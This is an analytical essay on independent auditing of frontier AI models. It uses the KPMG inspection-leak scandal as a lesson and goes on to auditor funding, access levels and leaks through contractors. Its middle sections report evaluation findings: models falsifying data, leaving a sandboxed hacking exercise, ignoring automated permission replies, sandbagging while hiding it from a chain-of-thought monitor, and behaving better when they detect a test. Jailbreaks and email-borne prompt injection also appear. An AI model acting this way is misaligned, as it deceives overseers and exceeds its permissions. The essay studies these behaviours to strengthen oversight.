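Congress passed a law in 2002 creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each accounting firm's audits and keeps secret which audits it has selected until it notifies the firm. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the largest firms, repeatedly obtained those selections early. KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

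The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. To improve its inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them.

On Sweet's first day at KPMG, his colleagues asked him over lunch about the PCAOB's inspections. According to Sweet's testimony, David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality, asked whether a particular bank was on the inspection list, and the next day told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days another partner, Thomas Whittle, asked for the whole list and got it. KPMG had already locked most of the 2015 files, and nobody seems to have altered them. But Sweet told some partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, and he gave its selection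 criteria to a consultant whom KPMG was paying to predict future inspections.

Sweet also urged KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who was still a PCAOB inspector. While the firm was considering her, she sent him a confidential document and told him about a cancelled inspection. She joined KPMG that August.

The next source was Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion. On 28 March 2016 he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) that he was seeking a job at KPMG at the time.

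KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but its policy allowed staff 45 days to finish assembling the supporting files, known as workpapers. Sweet, Holder and others went through the workpapers for seven banks and suggested revisions. David Britt, a partner, hid the purpose by telling colleagues that the work was part of a routine exercise covering 35 banks.

The 2016 inspections then found nothing wrong with how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where it had often drawn criticism. The PCAOB even picked out two of the bank audits as good examples. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them. The comparison is imperfect because the banks were different, but it suggests that the leak had made KPMG's auditing look better than it was.

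Wada supplied lists again in early 2017, and the February list covered 47 audits still in progress. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". Sweet warned one partner, who became suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone changed the relevant workpapers. The PCAOB had not detected the leak on its own.

After moving from the PCAOB to KPMG, Sweet also gave a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG compete for a different Spanish bank's business. AI developers fear the same kind of leak, in which a reviewer changes jobs and takes one company's secrets to its rival.

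The scheme involved both regulatory capture and a leak. Inspectors took or hoped for jobs at KPMG, the firm they were supposed to check, and the secrets they gave it compromised the inspections. Most of those secrets belonged to the reviewer, as would an AI evaluator's unpublished test questions.

Prosecutors and the SEC charged six people in January 2018. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on training exams, including by some auditors who altered a web link to lower the pass mark. In April 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to act after a subordinate told him about the leak (PCAOB, 2022). He neither admitted nor denied the findings.

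The criminal cases later failed. The fraud charges required the information to be property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in a separate case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property. According to the law firm King & Spalding, prosecutors conceded that they had not shown the PCAOB's information to be property either. By March 2024 the court had thrown out the four convictions that rested on guilty pleas, and the government had dropped the indictments of Middendorf and Wada (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison. Wada's lawyer told Law360 that his client had committed no crime (*2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*).

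These reversals depended on the legal meaning of property, not on whether the lists had leaked. A law that sets up an AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by making it an offence to leak the inspectorate's plans. KPMG's remedy, which is to lock its workpapers within two business days of issuing a report, is also worth copying. An AI developer could deposit its safety records, or their hashes, with a third party on the day it releases a model, so that nobody could quietly improve the records before an audit.

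### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In aircraft certification, the reviewer can be an employee of the company under review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve design work on the FAA's behalf. Few outsiders need to see the company's secrets, and the reviewers know the aircraft well. But these reviewers depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers.

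Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the company representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure. The survey does not prove that pressure caused the certification failures, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. The figure is still high for people whose job was to act for the regulator. A law that let an AI developer's safety staff approve its models on the government's behalf would put those staff in the same position.

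### How to pay an AI auditor

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluation groups rely on a mixture of donations and payments from AI companies. Some of these researchers work for such groups and could gain from a bigger market for audits. They want to forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but don't think that is enough. An auditor on a fixed fee can still worry about losing the next contract, and even an unpaid auditor can worry about losing access to the next model, because developers take part voluntarily and can stop.

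Brundage and colleagues suggest several other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and the businesses that buy AI services. Insurers have good reason to want an accurate report, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer may care little about disasters too large for it to pay for, which are the risks that worry many AI researchers most. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding model, citing a lack of evidence, but call for progress by the end of 2026.

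Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, except that the plants there had no role in running it and could not choose their auditors. Pooling the money would probably achieve much less if developers had a role in running the fund or could choose their auditors.

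In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence when it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven clients to meet the 15 per cent limit and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to buy a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. The labs' idea of confining each evaluator to one developer at a time would increase this dependence if the developer also paid, since nearly all the evaluator's income could come from one company.

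Share ownership is another problem because many AI experts own stock in companies where they used to work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly. An auditor may also own a small stake through an index fund, which seems too minor to worry about in most cases.

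### Conflict rules and existing ties

In December 2025 several evaluation groups, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and says that payment should not depend on the results.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. It covers employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling them. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The omission of job offers looks the most serious, because Holder passed information to KPMG while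 the firm was deciding whether to hire her.

Some ties between developers and evaluators are already public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman notes that the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups he criticises, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also objects that much of the field's money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Curi reports similar attacks on evaluators.

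None of this shows that anyone softened a report. A donor who fears AI might even prefer a harsh report, which would be the opposite bias.

### The cost of strict separation

The usual objection to strict rules is that AI has too few experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full time. A long cooling-off period, during which people who leave a developer may not audit it, would make it harder to recruit more. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such tie. They also want to train academics, who have many of the right skills.

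The reply is stronger against rules about where auditors have worked than against rules about where they go next. Auditors often get their expertise from having worked at a developer, whereas a future job there adds nothing to the current audit and gives them a reason to please the developer. Banning auditors from discussing jobs with a developer while auditing it, and from joining it for a year afterwards, would not deprive the audit of any knowledge. Their employer would probably have to pay them more to accept the ban.

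Brundage and colleagues also propose an auditor of auditors for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, check auditors' work, fine those who break the rules and withdraw their accreditation. It could pay more than the government does, and a significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the AI auditors, though her firm sells AI assurance.

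The KPMG case shows that an oversight body can be captured through its own staff. Higher pay would help, but giving inspectors less to leak would be cheaper. The PCAOB's lists of audits to be inspected were valuable because they existed weeks before the inspections, while KPMG could still change its files. An AI oversight body could choose part of its sample at random on the morning the inspection begins.

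## What model auditors are given now, and what deeper access adds

An honest and well-paid auditor can still miss a fault if the developer allows only a few days of testing. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside AI evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Only a few could test models early or use them in ways the public could not.

Those few include two government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with developers and has focused on national security since 2025. Among private groups, METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal its developer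 did not intend.

### The testing of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated its ability to carry out cyberattacks as "Critical", a rating it had given no earlier model. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work by outside testers.

| Tester | What it tested | Access and time |
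|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with a visible chain of thought for two of them |
| AISI | Unauthorised behaviour, and how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning | The raw chain of thought, for a limited time |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Help with biological weapons | Helpful-only versions with the filters off, and versions with safeguards |
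| Irregular, a security company | Cyberattacks | Tests in isolated environments with no public internet |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks | Grey-box access that showed which safeguard had blocked a request |

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A helpful-only version of a model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with harmful requests despite its training to refuse them.

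Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat the result as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, either way. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples, and Apollo had little time to find out whether this changed the model's behaviour. Apollo had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 at the start of the year.

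AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The raw chain of thought showed that Astra sometimes recognised the replies to its requests for permission as automated and went ahead anyway. It also showed that Astra often considered whether the whole exercise was a simulation, which an evaluator who saw only the model's actions might not have known. AISI could not yet tell how far such thoughts explained the attacks, and was running further experiments.

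### Access that developers can limit or withdraw

Receiving deeper information can limit an auditor's freedom to publish. OpenAI shared sensitive material with METR for its evaluation of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, so the company's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR stated that none of the other reports on its website had needed approval. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement takes a developer very little effort to make, and METR had to take it on trust.

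An evaluator can also run out of time to test the final version of a model. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside red teams had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Its earlier results therefore covered different safeguards from the ones OpenAI released. Extra access to the model's internals would not have helped much if AISI still could not test the final configuration.

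Anthropic has given government reviewers more access at some times than at others. In 2025 it said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026.

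Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. Nothing published shows that Anthropic was retaliating. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but it had limited Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let AISI test it. Whatever the reason, a government institute with long experience of these models had no way to insist on access. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. That would work only if the auditor could still publish a verdict.

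METR tested Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic reports that METR's results for Claude Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported similar agreement on Mythos 5. Such agreement is more convincing when readers know what the outside tester could have found, because two groups running similar tests may miss the same problem.

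Outsiders have occasionally examined a company's own argument about risk as well as its model. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, count this review among the first real audits of frontier AI. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on safeguards and withheld details that could help attackers. It showed some trusted outsiders the scenarios it uses to plan for biological attacks.

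### Two ways to grade an audit

Evaluators, developers and regulators have no agreed way to describe all these differences. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each covering access to the model, information about it, and time to use both.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can send prompts to several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. They can read the chain of thought and turn the safety filters off. The developer also describes its safeguards and says which potentially dangerous topics the training data covered. Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, output probabilities and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests. Level 3 adds activations, gradients, direct access to the safety filters, a breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer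 at the third.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level of access for minor updates and the middle one for releases with a significant jump in ability. They believe developers could offer the middle level today, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing safeguards could probably handle any that remain. Apollo had only three days with Astra, far less time than even the lowest level calls for, although it could read the chain of thought for most of that time.

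Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. They stress that the costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
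| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, or long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, training data, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
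| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cheapest audit would cost about as much as California's 2007 review of each voting system, which the state expected to cost $262,000, not adjusted for inflation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of audit for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say nobody can yet audit at the top two levels, and guess that the third might be possible in early 2027 if developers and funders invest heavily.

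The access levels describe what a developer gives an auditor for one evaluation, while the assurance levels describe what an auditor can conclude about a whole company. An auditor who spent two months with the activations and gradients of a developer's flagship model would have Charnock and colleagues' top level of access, but could still learn nothing about a riskier model that only the company's staff use.

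Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. It can also happen when the developer changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the tests, or when the public service is secure but the servers that store the weights are not. Huawei's reviewers risked a similar error for years because they did not know whether the code they reviewed in Banbury matched the code in British networks.

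An auditor's report would be clearer if it stated both the access level and the assurance level. Readers would then know which tests were possible and how far to trust the conclusion.

### Do auditors with deeper access find more?

The tests of Astra offer a rough comparison, because OpenAI's testers and four outside organisations both tried to jailbreak it. OpenAI's testers, who could use the chain of thought and the internal policies behind the safeguards, found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop cyberattacks. OpenAI then added protections against those jailbreaks. The outside organisations had only grey-box access and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria.

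OpenAI says its testers' privileged access gave them "a significant advantage". They also had the advantage of computing power, as one part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The testers and the group they were compared with may also have judged success differently.

A similar gap appeared in the hacking tests. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in real browsers and phones, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and had it attack widely used, hardened software. Astra broke into the official release of a browser after 41 hours in total, and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. This suggests that an outside test with fewer resources can make a model look less dangerous, though the targets differed, so it does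 not prove that Irregular missed something it should have found. With the same tools and time, Irregular could have run OpenAI's test through an ordinary connection, without access to the weights.

Controlled experiments on deeper access have had mixed results. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, it barely helped auditors measure bias but did help them detect lies, except for some unfamiliar kinds. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams with both the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. This is good evidence for deep access in general, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. A developer that wanted to protect its weights could reasonably ask for an experiment that tests the two separately before giving auditors the weights.

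Charnock and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous abilities or misbehaviour that ordinary prompts had missed. One technique changes a model's activations directly, which can expose behaviour that safety training has hidden. These studies used models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a proprietary model, so the evidence for it comes from open models and developers' own research.

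### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of ordinary evaluations. This is the main argument in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026).

Apollo and OpenAI ran an experiment in which they altered the reasoning of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have measured the 13.2 per cent rate and had no way to discover the 24.2 per cent rate.

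This is strong evidence that awareness of a test can change a model's behaviour. But the researchers needed to edit o3's written reasoning, which an evaluator could do without seeing the model's activations or weights. The o3 result therefore supports letting evaluators edit a model's reasoning, which requires less than full white-box access.

The evidence for examining activations, a model's internal activity, comes from Anthropic. Its researchers found signs of unspoken test awareness in the activations of the model Mythos Preview in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned it openly in only 0.8 per cent. A newer method, which translates activations into words, found signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true rate of unspoken awareness, so the accuracy of either method is hard to judge. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness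 in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

The Astra tests have since strengthened Apollo's argument, because they suggest that the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately failed. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent for Sol.

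AISI also estimated the difficulty of the competition maths problems that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Measured in time, that difficulty rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 for Astra. An auditor who depends on the chain of thought can't see reasoning that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It is studying ways to monitor activations but has not shown that they would have caught Astra's deliberate failures.

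Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that outsiders get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from these rules, but the last one still seems sensible. It would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows what its staff used, and the required access would expand automatically as the developer's internal methods improved.

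### Time, unfiltered models and internal records

The opposing view is that auditors should ask for other things before access to weights. Most of the limits that evaluators reported in 2026 had little to do with weights. Apollo had three days with Astra. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent, and could not test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. An evaluator with three days would probably learn little from a model's activations, since white-box methods usually take longer to set up.

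Testing a helpful-only version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, can also change a result more than access to internals does. OpenAI tested Astra on practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon might need. The released model answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80 per cent, but it declined to answer many of them. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90 per cent. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and the simplest way to find it would be to put the same questions to a helpful-only version.

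Internal records can expose faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Staff who read the transcripts found that some early versions of the model had worked out the number from a computer setting whose name included "single_true". An auditor who received only the scores could have mistaken them for evidence of skill in biology.

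Training details matter for a similar reason. AISI warned that its estimate of Astra's unwritten reasoning might be too high if the model had seen the maths problems during training. Further prompting is unlikely to settle whether it had, but searching the training data might.

These examples are a good case for giving priority to time, helpful-only models and records, since providing them also carries less risk of theft than sharing the weights. But they don't make white-box access unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues point out that a back door hidden in a model may be very hard to find with prompts, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. They add that output probabilities can save time, because an evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result. A developer with a tight release date could therefore offer deeper access to make up for some, but not all, of the lost testing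 time.

The best order probably depends on the auditor's question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon should start with the helpful-only version. If the auditor suspects that the model behaves well only during tests, activations are more useful, because the auditor can't trust the model's answers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. A Code of Practice gives more detail for companies that sign it, and calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues believe their three access levels match these phrases, and that the lowest is therefore the minimum a company could offer.

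The Code is more precise about time, treating 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about seven times as long as Apollo had with Astra, if its three days were working days. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation, and a developer might argue that several short tests by different groups add up to an adequate review.

According to Apollo, the Code also says that a company's own evaluators should have the chain of thought, activations and gradients where appropriate. A rule of equal access would give outside evaluators the same access. Apollo suggests that officials could do this by issuing guidance on what "state of the art" means, without changing the law.

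Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer has complied, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 78 requires the people who handle this material to protect trade secrets. These powers are closer to California's authority over voting-machine vendors than to the labs' voluntary arrangements, because the developer does not decide whether the review takes place.

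In the United States, outside testing before release still depends largely on agreements such as CAISI's. State laws on frontier AI also cover fewer risks than the European Code. Brundage and colleagues found that the Code fully covers information security, deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover the first but only partly cover the other two.

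The American government could also use its power as a customer. Apollo points to two sections of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence law, that could support standard evaluations of the frontier models the government buys for high-stakes work. A developer could still refuse to give evaluators deeper access, but might lose the contract.

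## Leaks of AI models and training details through trusted outsiders

AI developers have lost secrets through outsiders they trusted, which helps explain why they hesitate to give auditors more access. The outsiders in the known cases were researchers, contractors and a data supplier. The leaks ranged from a complete set of weights to the format of a web address.

### LLaMA and the researchers who received copies

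In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers so that they could work on its safety and security. Somebody then published the whole model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The uploader may have been an approved researcher or someone who got a copy from one. Meta had chosen who received the model but did little to control what happened to it after that. In a letter quoted by Hurel and colleagues, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley faulted Meta for not restricting access to the underlying data, software and model.

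The senators sent their letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that June. By then Meta could not recall the copies, and anyone who had one could retrain it for purposes Meta would never allow. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, started from a model that anyone could download and claimed to have trained it further on data about malware, a method that would also work on a leaked model.

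Meta approved who could receive the model weights, but it didn't require that they need them. Safety researchers can usually do their work without having their own copy of the weights. Meta gave them copies anyway, so a single careless recipient could expose the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The people who gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model, but no report suggests that they obtained its weights. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. These organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and about 40 others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos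 AI model* (2026).

A small group outside the programme gained access to Mythos on the same day, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. According to a long extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group used a private channel on the chat service Discord to hunt for information about unreleased models. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through work for a contractor. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train AI.

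The person also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group had used Mythos only for tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided questions about cybersecurity, so that Anthropic would not notice.

Anthropic confirmed much less. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The statement did not confirm how the group had found the model or whether it could use others. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). These reports appeared while Anthropic was still investigating, and it is unclear what the company concluded.

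If Bloomberg's source is right, the login came from contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, which makes this the closest known case to a leak through an auditor. But "evaluating" could mean anything from scoring answers for quality to testing for dangerous abilities, and Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. Anthropic used the word "vendor", which suggests a paid supplier more than an independent auditor. The difference may not matter much for security, because an auditor would probably have a similar account.

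David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. The number of people does matter, as the leak-probability formula for cleared workers shows, but Lindner may have been counting the wrong people. The group had to guess where Mythos was, so Anthropic had presumably not told the group's member. The risk depended on how many people had logins that would work once they found the model, and that number could have been larger than the approved list. Lindner also argued that if a Discord group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence.

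In June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

### Training details held by contractors

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that one of Anthropic's contractors had left a folder open to anyone who found it. The folder contained guidance that the contractor's workers needed on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. Business Insider found no evidence that anyone had misused the contents, according to Hurel and colleagues. A list like this could save a competitor some time in choosing sources, but it falls far short of what they would need to reproduce the model.

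The breach at Mercor shows how a minor detail can become important. Hackers obtained information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, which works with several leading developers. The format of a model's web address is hardly a secret by itself, but it became valuable to the Discord group because one of its members already had a working login.

Anyone who has to redact an audit report will find it hard to judge which details are safe to print. A lawyer who checks each line separately might see no harm in printing the internal name of a model or server, and might be right about that line on its own. But the harm would depend on what information readers already had, which neither the auditor nor the developer can know.

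### Seven kinds of risk

Hurel and colleagues led a taskforce that sorted the dangers of outside access into seven categories, drawing on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists in late 2025. Google, which supported the project, has a stake in limiting auditors' access because it has its own models to protect. The taskforce still argued against a blanket restriction on access.

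| Category | What goes wrong | The taskforce's example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy by taking the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have imitated its models |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | A former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets |
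| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a back door | WormGPT |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safety controls without changing the model | Hidden instructions in an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | An error or weak protection leaves sensitive material open | LLaMA |
| Credential compromise | Someone exploits an outsider's login | Thieves who used a chatbot's access tokens to take data from Salesforce customers |
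| Access persistence | An outsider's access continues after it should have ended | The contractor's open folder |

The Mythos case fits credential compromise best, because the group used a contractor's login to reach a model that Anthropic had not meant to share with it. If the contract work had already ended, the case would also involve access persistence. Reports differ on whether it had. SiliconANGLE describes the group's member as working for the contractor, while the extract on Slashdot refers to work the person had performed.

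The taskforce seems to have misclassified two of its examples. Meta's weak controls on LLaMA can fairly be described as accidental exposure, but uploading the entire model to BitTorrent was deliberate, and for Meta the result was the same as model theft. The contractor's folder looks like accidental exposure, since no outsider's permission had outlasted its purpose. These labels affect which remedy people choose. For example, putting an expiry date on every account would not have protected the folder, because people could open it without an account.

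The taskforce also rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk, from low to high. The ratings combine research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The taskforce rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type overall. It rated permission to read the internals high for both model theft and accidental exposure, and sending prompts among the least dangerous types.

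Mythos fits poorly into a ranking based on depth of access. The group could apparently only send prompts, but that was the access Anthropic was trying to restrict. When a model can find serious flaws in other people's software, black-box access may be enough for an attacker. An auditor testing such a model needs a well-protected account even if the developer never shares the weights.

### Thefts by staff and copying by customers

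Developers' own employees can also take secrets. In February 2025 US prosecutors brought new charges against a former Google engineer, accusing him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies. The material allegedly described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Hurel and colleagues could not tell from the case details whether anyone had used the material to replicate a model.

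An auditor would rarely need to know so much about a data centre. The taskforce rated the risk of capability reconstruction from access to computing infrastructure as low, even though its main example of that risk involved infrastructure secrets. The rating may be reasonable for an evaluator who learns only which chips a developer uses, but it would be too low for someone who could read the designs of the whole system.

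Ordinary customers can copy some of a model's abilities without special access. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had sent large numbers of automated queries to OpenAI's models and trained on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The allegation concerned misuse of OpenAI's ordinary service, not a break-in. Researchers including Nicholas Carlini have also shown that outsiders can recover part of a commercial language model itself.

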